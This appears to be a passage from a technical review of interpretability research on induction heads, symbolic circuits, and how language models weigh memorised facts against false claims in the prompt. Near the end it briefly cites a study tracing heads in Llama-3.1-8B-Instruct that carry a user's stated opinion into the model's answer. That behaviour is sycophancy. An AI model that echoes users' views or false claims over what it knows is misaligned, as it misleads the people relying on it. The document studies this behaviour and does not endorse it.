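The researchers found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third token of each example to the earlier token it repeats. At the second "iac", they attend to the first "iac" and pass on its position in the example, which gives the third token the role A. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third tokens of the two examples and pass on the role A. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the token with that role in the last example, "ks", and copy it.

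To check that the first two groups carry roles and not words, Yang and colleagues paired prompts like these:

| Prompt | Pattern | Right answer | Role of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iac ilege iac \| ptest yi ptest \| ks ixe` | ABA | ks | A |
| `ilege iac iac \| yi ptest ptest \| ixe ks` | ABB | ks | B |

They recorded a head's output on the second prompt and inserted it while the model processed the first. If the head carries the word "ks", this should change nothing, because the answer is "ks" in both. If it carries the role B, the model should now favour "ixe", which is the B of the first prompt. They scored each head by how far the logits moved in that direction:

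$$s = \big(f(c^*)[\text{ixe}] - f(c^*)[\text{ks}]\big) - \big(f(c)[\text{ixe}] - f(c)[\text{ks}]\big),$$

where $f(c)$ gives the logits for the first prompt and $f(c^*)$ the logits after the insertion. If "ks" leads by 4 before the insertion and "ixe" leads by 1 after it, the score is 1 − (−4) = 5. For retrieval heads, they used prompts with the same pattern but swapped the last two tokens, so that the word changed and the role did not.

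Few heads had a clear effect, and they appeared across the layers in the expected order. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any group one after another, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost no heads were left. This comparison is a lenient control, since the lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to matter, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

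The first two groups produced similar outputs for the same role even when different tokens filled it, but these outputs also retained some information about the tokens, so the roles are not perfectly abstract.

Most symbolic induction heads resemble function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, more than ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with the function-vector score, but only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, which identifies ordinary induction heads. The same kind of head therefore seems to help models both with familiar tasks, such as giving antonyms, and with patterns of random tokens. Song and colleagues used prefix matching to choose which heads to remove, so they probably left most symbolic induction heads in place.

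The ABA task requires no memorised facts, because the prompt shows which tokens are the same. But in `baseball is $#`, the relation between baseball and volleyball comes from the model's weights. Yang and colleagues later extended the study to 13 models and added two tasks, including verbal analogies, which presumably require knowledge of word meanings. They found good evidence for the three groups of heads in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, and less clear evidence in GPT-2. This suggests that similar heads can work with relations the model has to recall, although the study was not designed to locate the recall.

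Models seem to have this machinery before they see any examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples. With no examples, accuracy was 1%, since the model had no way to tell which pattern to follow. Inserting internal activity from prompts with examples raised accuracy to 56%. Function vectors raised it to as much as 86%, but only if the retrieval stage was intact. The insertions at the induction stage also worked between prompts with no tokens in common, so they could not have been carrying a particular word. Wessel concludes that examples supply the input to a circuit already in the weights. If so, the weights contribute a procedure as well as memorised facts.

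Models can also follow such patterns without the full three-stage circuit. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They stored the two tokens of the incomplete example along separate directions in the residual stream. For one of the two patterns, they rotated these directions so that the output layer would read the correct token. Even feed-forward networks without attention showed similar signs of representing roles.

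### Rules defined in the prompt

Some prompts define both the symbols and the rule for combining them. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, used puzzles like this one:

`A=red, B=blue, D=pink, B S D = pink blue pink; A S B = ?`

S is a rule that puts colours in a certain order. In the worked example, pink comes from the third symbol (D) and blue from the first (B), so S means "third, first, third". In the question, the third symbol is B, which is blue, and the first is A, which is red. The answer is "blue red blue".

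A small transformer, with two layers to read the puzzle and two to write the answer, solved 94% of 2,000 new puzzles after training on 10,000. Its attention heads follow the same steps. Some link each colour in the worked example to the position of its symbol, so that pink becomes "third". Others do this for the question, so that blue becomes "third" and red "first". The final head then copies the colour whose position matches.

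To test this, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B inside the model. The final head's attention moved to the wrong colour, as they expected, and accuracy fell to 76%. It didn't fall further because other heads do similar work. Unlike in the ABA task, they found no function vectors. Simple classifiers identified the rule from the model's internal vectors no better than chance. The circuit also depends on the order of the symbols, and writing "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced accuracy to chance.

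The test puzzles were new combinations, but they were the same kind of puzzle as the training ones, so they count as familiar prompts. The model still could not have recalled the answers, because the symbols change meaning from one puzzle to the next. This is a minor counterexample to the prediction that models answer familiar prompts by recall, since that prediction is about models trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

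### Adding one to a familiar sum

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) comes closest to showing the combination that the hypothesis describes. Given "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", a model should answer 7. Ordinary addition comes from the weights, and the extra 1 comes from the prompt. All six models tested could do this, and accuracy rose with the number of examples. In that test, the right answer never appeared among the examples, so copying an earlier answer could not help.

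They then traced how Gemma-2 (9B) adds the extra one. At the "=" in "1+1=", the early layers have presumably prepared the answer 2, but the prompt continues with 3. Previous-token heads at the 3 attend to the "=" before it and detect the difference. At the last "=", function-induction heads attend to the earlier answers, 3 and 5, and pass on the add-one operation. Heads in the last two layers seem to combine this with the sum prepared for "3+3", turning 6 into 7.

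Ye and colleagues disabled six function-induction heads by replacing their outputs with those from a prompt whose examples had ordinary answers. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six random heads had little effect. The model can therefore lose the rule it took from the prompt and still do the arithmetic it learned in training.

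The heads can also apply the rule to a prompt that contains no arithmetic. Given "2=2, 3=", a model normally answers 3, but adding the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones shifted the prediction towards 4. Each head supplies only part of the function. For an input $x$, one head promotes $x+1$, another suppresses $x-1$, a third promotes all digits above $x$, and a fourth suppresses $x$.

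The same six heads are involved in other tasks that shift an answer. Ye and colleagues tested sums that are off by two, a Caesar cipher that replaces each letter with a later one, and multiple-choice questions that require the letter after the right one. The multiple-choice task is another clear case of combination, because the model has to find the right answer before it can shift the letter. Disabling the heads lowered accuracy substantially on all three tasks, and the model mostly gave the unshifted answer instead. Some accuracy remained on the cipher and the multiple-choice questions, so other heads must contribute to those two tasks.

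Base-8 addition shows how crude the mechanism is. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, so 25+16 is 43 instead of 41. The model seems to add in base 10 and then sometimes add 2 to the result, which is right only when the last digits add up to 8 or more. In some of those sums, such as 13+35=50, the first digit of the base-10 answer, 48, also has to change. The table shows the results for 100 prompts of each type.

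| Correction needed | Example | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Prompts with the right correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60+16 | 76 | 76 | 93 |
| Last digit only | 25+16 | 41 | 43 | 14 |
| Both digits | 13+35 | 48 | 50 | 16 |

When the heads were disabled, the model never corrected a digit, so it needs them for base-8 addition, but it hasn't learned when to use them.

Off-by-one addition supports the hypothesis in that the model clearly uses both its weights and the prompt. However, Ye and colleagues did not study the feed-forward layers, so the source of the ordinary sum is still an assumption. The model may have memorised "3+3=6", but it probably calculates the larger sums, which involved numbers up to 999.

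### Syllogisms in letters and in words

A syllogism can have the same form with letters or with words, so it is well suited to testing whether familiar content changes the mechanism a model uses. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the answer is C.

If the model only copied what followed the earlier "A are", it would wrongly answer B. Heads in the early layers do promote B for this reason. To correct this, the circuit depends on induction heads at the second B, which detect that it repeats an earlier one. A later head uses this signal to suppress B, and mover heads carry C to the end of the prompt.

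For letters, the circuit was both necessary and sufficient. Performance fell when the researchers removed its heads, and recovered fully when they kept these heads and removed the others. It also worked with numbers in place of letters, and with "Each A is B" in place of "All A are B". The results for words depended on whether the premises were true:

| Content | Example of a conclusion | Circuit necessary? | Circuit sufficient? |
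|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | All A are C | Yes | Yes |
| Words, true premises | All men are mortal | Yes | Largely |
| Words, false premises | All pilots are blond | Yes | No |

Kim and colleagues attribute the failure on false premises to other heads that bring in knowledge about the world. To test this, they changed the subject of the syllogism, such as "men", which should not affect the answer. In syllogisms built from letters, the change made no difference on average to the model's preference for the right answer, measured as a logit difference. In syllogisms built from words, it reduced that preference by 0.66 on average, though the effect varied widely between syllogisms (standard deviation 1.27). The result still suggests that associations with particular words influence the answer.

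This is the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis. The model relies on the circuit alone for the letter version, and it still needs the circuit for the word version, where it also uses stored knowledge. Two things weaken this counterexample. The researchers removed the whole circuit, including the suppression and mover heads, so the result doesn't show the effect of the induction heads alone. And "All A are B" is a standard textbook example that may well have appeared in GPT-2's training data, unlike `baseball is $#`.

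Kim and colleagues found compatible patterns in Llama-3.2-1B and the larger Pythia models, and a variant in Qwen2.5. GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60% on four of 15 forms of syllogism, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four.

### Whether these mechanisms are still induction

Function-induction heads still do a loose form of prefix matching, since they work with previous-token heads and attend to what followed an earlier "=", but they then change a number instead of copying one. Ye and colleagues describe this as a generalisation, in which an ordinary induction head infers a constant function, $f(x) = B$, and a function-induction head infers $f(x) = x + 1$. "Induction" seems a fair name for this, and a reasonable one for symbolic induction heads, which take the next role in a pattern from the examples. The name fits the syllogism circuit less well, because induction heads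 are only one part of that circuit and help the model avoid a copying error. The puzzle circuit ends in copying, but it selects the colour by position, so "variable lookup" would describe it better.

The meaning of the hypothesis depends on the definition of "induction heads". Song and colleagues use the term for heads with high prefix-matching scores. Under that definition, the hypothesis leaves out the heads that matter most for the ABA task, which is about as unfamiliar as a prompt can be. A broader definition, which includes any head that infers a pattern from examples and applies it at the end of the prompt, would also cover function-vector heads. Models need those for familiar tasks too, so the need for induction heads would no longer distinguish unfamiliar prompts from familiar ones.

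## Prompts that contradict what the model knows

A conflict prompt makes a false claim about something the model knows, then asks about it:

`The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:`

If the model recalls the fact, it answers "Warsaw", which appears nowhere in the prompt. If it copies, it answers "London". The output therefore shows which one the model used, unlike on a task such as classifying lettuce with ordinary labels, where recall and copying would both produce "plant". The output doesn't show how close the model came to giving the other answer, or whether that answer was also available inside the model.

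Either answer is acceptable, because the prompt leaves open whether the model should correct the claim or go along with it. The share of "Warsaw" answers therefore measures how much the model relies on recall rather than the prompt, not its accuracy. The third prediction, that models answer familiar prompts by recall, suggests that this share should be higher for better-known countries.

### Common and rare countries

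Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this by pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts. They used GPT-2 and the Pythia models and measured familiarity by counting how often each name occurs in Pythia's public training data.

The more often a country appeared in the data, the more often the models gave its real capital. They were also less likely to repeat a common false capital, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir, whichever country the question was about. Perhaps the stored fact that Beijing is the capital of China makes models less likely to give it as the answer for Poland, but Yu and colleagues did not test this. Larger models gave the real capital more often, up to the largest Pythia tested, which has 2.8 billion parameters. As model size increased, this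 change appeared first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. Across all six kinds, the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that a larger model always gave a larger share. Part of this correlation arises because small models never learned some of the facts, so they could not give the memorised answers. The trend also fails within some families. On company headquarters, for example, larger Pythia models tended to give fewer memorised answers.

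Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of frequency using how often each country's name appears in a mixture of web pages, news and Wikipedia. They found a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of memorised answers for the tenth of countries with the rarest names and the tenth with the most common.

| Model | Rarest countries | Most common countries |
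|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4b | 10.8 | 67.1 |
| Pythia-12b | 10.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0 | 65.9 |
| Ministral-3 Base 14B | 32.4 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4 | 9.3 |

Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, shows no effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that it may have seen so much text (a reported 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia) that it firmly stored the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries. They also suggest that general word frequency may be a poor guide to Qwen's training data. The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-Base-4B was trained on the same amount and shows one of the largest effects. And if Qwen3-32B had firmly stored every capital, one might expect it to give the real capital often, but it did so for only about one prompt in eight.

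Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence before questions about films, books and similar subjects. The commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it 97.6 to 99.1% of the time. In four of the five models tested, the subject's popularity again made little difference.

Popularity did matter in all five when the model answered the question first and then read that a new source disagreed. In this version, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer for 84.6% of the least popular subjects and 53.8% of the most popular ones. Jeripity Venkata interprets this as stored knowledge competing with the document. However, the model's earlier answer was already in the conversation, so a model that stuck to it may have copied it from there. The effect of popularity suggests that stored knowledge still played some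 role, since copying alone should work as well for an obscure film as for a famous one.

### The wording of the question

Familiarity has a large effect in many models, but wording can have a larger one. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence the same and changed only the wording that followed it. With "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", Qwen3-14B ranked the real capital above the false one for 0% of the prompts. The figure was 71% with "The capital of Poland is" and 95% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.1% with the first wording to 95.2% with the last. The phrase "of course" probably suggests that common knowledge should follow, but the study did not establish why it works.

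These results suggest that the model relies on the prompt far less than the standard format implies. They also weaken the evidence on frequency, because most of it comes from a single format. Qwen3-32B might show a frequency effect if the wording split its responses more evenly between the two answers.

Other changes to the prompt reveal more about how the copying works:

- **Negation.** When the first sentence denied that London is the capital, Pythia-160M still ranked London above Warsaw for 97% of such prompts, about the same as without the "not". For Pythia-12b, the share fell from 51% to 9%.
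- **Repetition.** Stating the false claim twice raised the share of false answers to between 85% and 97% in Pythia models of every size.
- **Distance.** With the question directly after the claim, Pythia-2.8b chose the false capital for 29% of prompts. A passage of 128 tokens about plant cells, inserted between the two, raised this to 93%. Placed before the claim instead, the same passage left it at 41%.

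The smallest model behaves as expected from token copying, which does not depend on whether a sentence affirms or denies something. The effect of repetition is also consistent with token copying, but the effect of distance is not. Fouilhé and colleagues find the distance effect hard to reconcile with induction heads that favour recent text. The basic induction circuit does not favour recent text, but it also does not explain why a passage about plant cells would increase copying. In many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the passage instead reduced copying, by as much as 38.8 points.

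In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) compared 19 ways of expressing the same false belief in 18 models. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" persuaded the models more often than reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London". To count as persuaded, a model had to answer "No" when asked if Paris is the capital and "Yes" when asked if London is. Copying "London" would not produce these answers, so a model can use a claim from the prompt without repeating any of its words.

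Jeripity Venkata found that telling the five models to use their own knowledge reduced the share of answers that followed the false sentence from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%. Further training can also make memorised answers more or less common. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, the version of Ministral-3 trained to follow instructions gave 20.9 points more memorised answers than the base model, while the equivalent training of Qwen3 reduced them by 12.7 points. This training probably did not make the capital of Poland much more or less familiar to either model.

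### Memory heads and context heads

To find out what happens inside the model, Yu and colleagues measured how much each attention head favoured one city over the other. If $o_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds at the final position, and $u$ is the vector that the output layer uses to score a word, the measure is

$$\Delta_h = o_h \cdot (u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}}).$$

A head that adds 1.2 to the logit of "Warsaw" and 0.2 to the logit of "London" scores 1. Heads with high scores are memory heads, and heads with strongly negative scores are context heads. Some heads of each type appeared consistently across the prompts.

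In Pythia-1.4b, they then multiplied the output of a single memory head, one of the model's 384 heads, by −0.7. The share of false capitals rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of real ones fell from 43% to 4%. The frequency of the country no longer made any difference. This is a large effect for one head, but a negative multiplier doesn't just remove the head's push towards "Warsaw", it turns it into a push away. The result therefore shows how strongly the head can influence the answer, not how much the model normally depends on it.

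Getting the model to give the memorised answer more often was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of real capitals only from 43% to 50%. The head's weights mainly promote geographical words, and it is not a general switch between memory and prompt. When Yu and colleagues used the same setting on CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer copied answers and more that were neither. The head seems to hold or retrieve geographical knowledge, which fits evidence from Geva and colleagues that attention heads store some facts themselves.

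*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) also located memory heads and context heads, mostly in later layers, and removed one kind or the other to control which answer the model gave. It acknowledges that removing heads would also disrupt any other functions they may have.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that even these labels depend on the prompt. They tested Gemma-2b with a single false sentence and with a coherent false passage. The table shows how much the probability of the false answer changed when they removed each of four influential heads.

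| Head | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads suppressed the false answer when the prompt contained one false sentence but promoted it when the prompt contained a false passage. The effects of removing several heads were also not additive. With a false passage and no heads removed, the probability of the real answer was 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A head's output depends on the output of earlier heads, so removing one head can change the effect of later ones.

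Li and colleagues offer a theory of why one head might serve both purposes. They consider a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on recall and induction together. In the example about Poland, the second head would be able to attend either to "London", because it follows an earlier "is", or to "Poland", because it is the subject of a stored fact. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the attention scores for these two positions, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ the strengths with which the head writes the copied word and the stored fact. The model gives the stored fact if

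$$e^{C_1}C_3 < e^{C_2}C_4.$$

With $C_1=3$, $C_2=2$, $C_3=1$ and $C_4=2$, the left side is 20.1 and the right side is 14.8, so the model answers "London". If more exposure to Poland in training raised $C_2$ to 2.5, the right side would be 24.4 and the model would answer "Warsaw". Ordinary training has been shown to produce such a head only in a simplified model with one layer and no softmax. Still, the theory explains how familiarity could shift the balance between recall and copying without turning either off.

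### Where the two answers compete

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced the recalled answer and the copied answer through the models' layers. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where recall gives "Apple" and copying gives "Google". They built 10,000 prompts from CounterFact for GPT-2 small and 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small gave the false answer for 96% of its prompts.

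To see how this happened, they applied the model's output layer to the vectors at intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. In GPT-2 small, the real answer was strongest at the subject in the early layers, and the false one at the word "Google". At the final position, the logits of both rose steadily, from below 1 to around 15, and the logit of "Google" began to exceed that of the real answer after the fifth of the 12 layers. Attention contributed more to this lead than the feed-forward layers did. The rise in both logits suggests that the model keeps recalling the fact while it copies, but this is weak evidence by itself because a logit is meaningful only relative to the logits of other words.

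Two heads in the last layers supplied almost 70% of the support for the real answer. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than attending to "iPhone" and promoting "Apple". *Copy Suppression* had already described these heads in its work on names. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of real answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

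Two re-examinations in 2025 reproduced most of these measurements but cast doubt on what they mean. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the subject contains the right answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. A model can complete "Nintendo DS Lite was developed by" with "Nintendo" by copying the first word of the product's name. Conflict prompts were meant to distinguish recall from copying, but for these prompts the output is the same either way.

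The problem strongly affected the main result. With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 small gave the real answer for 71% of prompts whose subject contained it. For the other prompts, it gave the real answer only 23% of the time and neither answer 45% of the time. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. Only 29% of its prompts contained the answer, and strengthening the heads raised the share of real answers on the rest from about 30% to about 40%.

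Campregher and colleagues also tested whether the heads suppress only false statements. They replaced each false statement with the true one, so that the prompt became "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". With these true prompts, multiplying the heads' attention by ten reduced the share of right answers to below 70% in both models. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general, which favours the right answer only when the prompt is false.

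Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that each model knows. But Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, even without the false sentence. For the other prompts, a false answer does not show that copying beat recall. After filtering the prompts properly, Dotsinski and colleagues still found the same heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

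The pattern was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Only one head clearly promoted the false answer, and support for the real one was spread over several. Disabling that one head, or strengthening the two that most promoted the real answer, raised the share of real answers only from 15% to 22%. Either this model spreads the effect more evenly across its heads, or the logit lens misses the heads that matter. Campregher and colleagues found that a head's role also varies by subject. One head in Pythia-6.9B promotes the false answer when the answer is a place and the real one when it is a language.

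Rewording the prompt increased the share of real answers about as much as altering the heads did. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", GPT-2 small gave the real answer for 49.8% of prompts instead of 5.0%. The two sets of prompts were not identical, so the comparison is approximate. Campregher and colleagues instead changed the first sentence to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google.", which raised the share of real answers from 4% to 22%. Both changes remove the word-for-word repetition that an ordinary induction head needs.

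### Steering a model towards copying or recall

If both answers are available inside a model, it should be possible to change which one it gives without changing the prompt. The best evidence that the real answer is available comes from Li and colleagues, who ran the model once, saved the outputs of a few selected heads, and then ran it again with scaled versions of those outputs added. The table shows the percentage of real answers from Gemma-2b, averaged over six kinds of fact.

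| | No false claim | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| With the added outputs | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

After a false passage, the original model almost never gave the real answer, but the adjusted model gave it nearly as often as if the passage had not been there. The researchers selected the heads using only a few prompts about capitals, and the added outputs came from the model's own processing of the same prompt. The method therefore supplied no outside facts, and the model could still recall the real answers even when it did not give them.

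Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, steered models in both directions with a single vector. They wrote pairs of sentences that contained the same false answer. In one pair, the relevant sentence places Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas, and the irrelevant one mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The steering vector is the difference between the average internal vectors for the two kinds of sentence:

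$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the model treat the false answer more like one from an irrelevant sentence, which should favour recall, while a negative $\alpha$ should favour copying. The experiments tested this on three models with one or two billion parameters.

Copying was easier to induce than recall. An $\alpha$ of −3 was enough, and steering worked at the subject, the false answer or the last token, with little loss of fluency. Inducing recall took an $\alpha$ of 30, made the output less fluent, and worked only at the false answer, where it stopped the model from attending to that word. However, steering towards recall had a higher peak success rate on one set of questions. It made Gemma2-2B produce the real answer up to 66% of the time, while steering towards copying produced the false one up to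 34% of the time.

The instructions may also explain part of the asymmetry. Farahani and colleagues instructed the model in every prompt to copy the answer from the text if it was there, and to use its own knowledge only if it wasn't. Steering towards recall therefore had to overcome an instruction that favoured copying. They acknowledge that this may have shaped their results. Still, Yu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-1.4b with no such instruction, so it is probably real, though the tenfold difference in $\alpha$ may overstate it.

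### False statements and arbitrary symbols

The third prediction holds only in a weaker form. In many models, familiarity makes recall more likely to determine the answer. But one false sentence in the prompt can make a model answer "London" to a question about a country that appears often in its training data, even though the correct answer can still be recovered from inside the model. Recall and copying are both active on the same prompt, and familiarity is one of several influences on the outcome.

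The fourth prediction, that unfamiliarity decides which mechanism a model uses, has less support. Even when the country and the false claim stay the same, adding "of course" and dropping the question format can move Qwen3-14B from never preferring the real capital to almost always preferring it. The familiarity of the wording doesn't seem to explain this change, because "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" is hardly a rarer kind of text than "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The alternative account, that the need to copy decides which mechanism the model uses, does not explain it either, because the model never needs to copy when it already knows the answer.

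It is also uncertain how much of the copying depends on induction heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified the ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that do most to carry a user's stated opinion into the answer. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads met the two usual criteria for an induction head, prefix matching and copying, and none of the ten was among them. The ten heads carried the opinion into the answer even when the user described the answer without using any of its words. A model that follows the prompt may therefore be using heads that are not part of the hypothesis.

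Song and colleagues treat false statements and arbitrary symbols as two ways to make a prompt unfamiliar, but they are unfamiliar in different respects:

| Prompt | Are the words familiar? | Does a stored answer compete? |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is | Yes | Yes, "Warsaw" |
| The capital of Plimia is Dorvo. The capital of Plimia is | Partly | No |
| `The capital of &^ is #$. The capital of &^ is` | Partly | No |

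The prompt about Poland uses only common words, but its claim is strange, and the model's stored knowledge works against the copied answer. When a model classifies lettuce with symbols as labels, stored knowledge instead helps it find the symbol to copy. The hypothesis describes only this second relationship and doesn't explain what happens when recall and copying produce different answers.

Removing the induction heads and running all three prompts would separate these kinds of unfamiliarity. If the model failed only on the symbols, the strangeness of the tokens would be the likely cause. If it also failed to answer "Dorvo" but still answered "London", it would presumably have another way to copy familiar words. If it switched from "London" to "Warsaw", that would be direct evidence that the induction heads had been suppressing recall.

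## When small models learn to copy and when they memorise

When researchers train a small model from scratch on artificial data, they know exactly which prompts are familiar to it. They can also change one property of the data, such as how often an item occurs, then retrain the model and see whether it copies or memorises.

### Copying random segments

Song and colleagues trained a model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no feed-forward layers. Its vocabulary has 64 tokens, some much more common than others, and each training sequence is 64 tokens long. A random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appears twice in every sequence, with other random tokens before, between and after the two copies. The model has to predict the second copy. The score excludes the first five tokens of that copy, because the model needs a few tokens to detect that a repeat has begun.

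The unfamiliar test sequences differ from the training sequences in two ways. All 64 tokens are equally common, and the repeated segment has 25 tokens, which is longer than any in training.

The model learned in two phases. In the first, it learned only which tokens are common and predicted the most common one regardless of what came before. This reduced its errors on familiar sequences but not on unfamiliar ones. Around step 2,000, errors on both suddenly dropped. At the same time, the matrices of the two heads became aligned, so the second head could use the first one's output. The first head now attended to the previous token and the second matched tokens, forming an induction circuit. The model ended up with fewer errors on the unfamiliar sequences than on the familiar ones, because the unfamiliar ones had longer repeats, which are a stronger signal.

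A one-layer model never left the first phase. After 20,000 steps, its predictions still matched the token frequencies of the training data, even on test sequences where all tokens were equally common. Three larger models, the biggest with eight layers and eight heads per layer, went through the same sudden transition as the two-layer model.

Memorising segments could not help in this experiment, because every training step used new sequences, so Song and colleagues also trained the model on segments from a fixed pool. With a pool of 1,000 segments, it still learned to copy. With 750 it needed more steps, and with fewer than about 740 it did not learn to copy within 20,000 steps. It could still do well on familiar sequences by memorising the segments, especially when the pool was small. In a model trained on a pool of 100, neither head's attention followed the repetition in an unfamiliar sequence.

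The number 740 depends on the model, the training settings and the limit of 20,000 steps, and a longer run might have succeeded with a smaller pool. It is still surprisingly low, given that there are about a billion billion possible segments of ten tokens. Fewer than a thousand examples were enough for the model to learn a rule that works on segments that were not in its training data.

The two outcomes look like this:

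| Pool of training segments | Familiar sequences | Unfamiliar sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Copies | Copies |
| 100 | Recites memorised segments | Fails |

Neither row matches the hypothesis, which would put recall in the first column and copying in the second. The model trained on 1,000 segments may also have memorised some of them, as its attention patterns cannot rule this out. The experiment does show that the same model, trained on the same task, can learn either mechanism depending on how varied its training data are.

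### When position gives the answer away

A model can also copy the right token without learning the copying rule. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, proved when this happens in a simple case. Each of their sequences contains a special token, the trigger, twice. At the second trigger, the model has to output the token that followed the first one. In training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If T is the trigger, o the answer and x any filler token, a sequence with three filler tokens in each gap is

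`x x x T o x x x T`

An induction head would find o because it follows a T. But the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5, so the model could instead learn to copy from position 5 whenever it is at position 9. Both methods are always right on the training data. They differ on a test sequence with unequal gaps:

`x T o x x x x x T`

The second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3. An induction head finds it, while the positional shortcut copies a filler token.

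Which method the model learns depends on how varied the gaps are. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of training sequences with gaps of length $\ell$. The max-sum ratio is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

If every gap has length 3, the top and bottom are the same and $R = 1$. If lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, the shares cancel and

$$R = \frac{1/3}{1/3+1/4+1/5+1/6+1/7+1/8} \approx 0.27.$$

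The theorem gives two thresholds for $R$, both on the order of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of different tokens that can be the trigger. The trained model copies correctly for every combination of gaps that fits into its context if $R$ is below the lower threshold, and fails on some sequences if $R$ is above the upper one. The theorem does not specify the constants, so it does not determine whether 0.27 is low enough in a particular case.

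The proof follows what training writes into the head's query-key matrix. Sequences with gap $\ell$ strengthen a positional link, from the position of the second trigger to the position of the answer, by about $q_\ell/(2\ell+3)$. They also strengthen a token link, from the trigger to whatever follows an earlier copy of it. Each gap length has its own positional link, but all lengths strengthen the same token link. If there are several possible triggers, each has its own token link and gets only $1/N$ of the total. With two triggers, the simplified formulas in the proof give these strengths:

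| Gap lengths in training | Max-sum ratio | Strongest positional link | Token link for each trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The positional link is twice as strong as the token link when there is a single gap length, but half as strong when there are six. Kawata and colleagues found the same reversal in the weights of models they trained on these two sets of gaps, with two triggers and 16 tokens in total.

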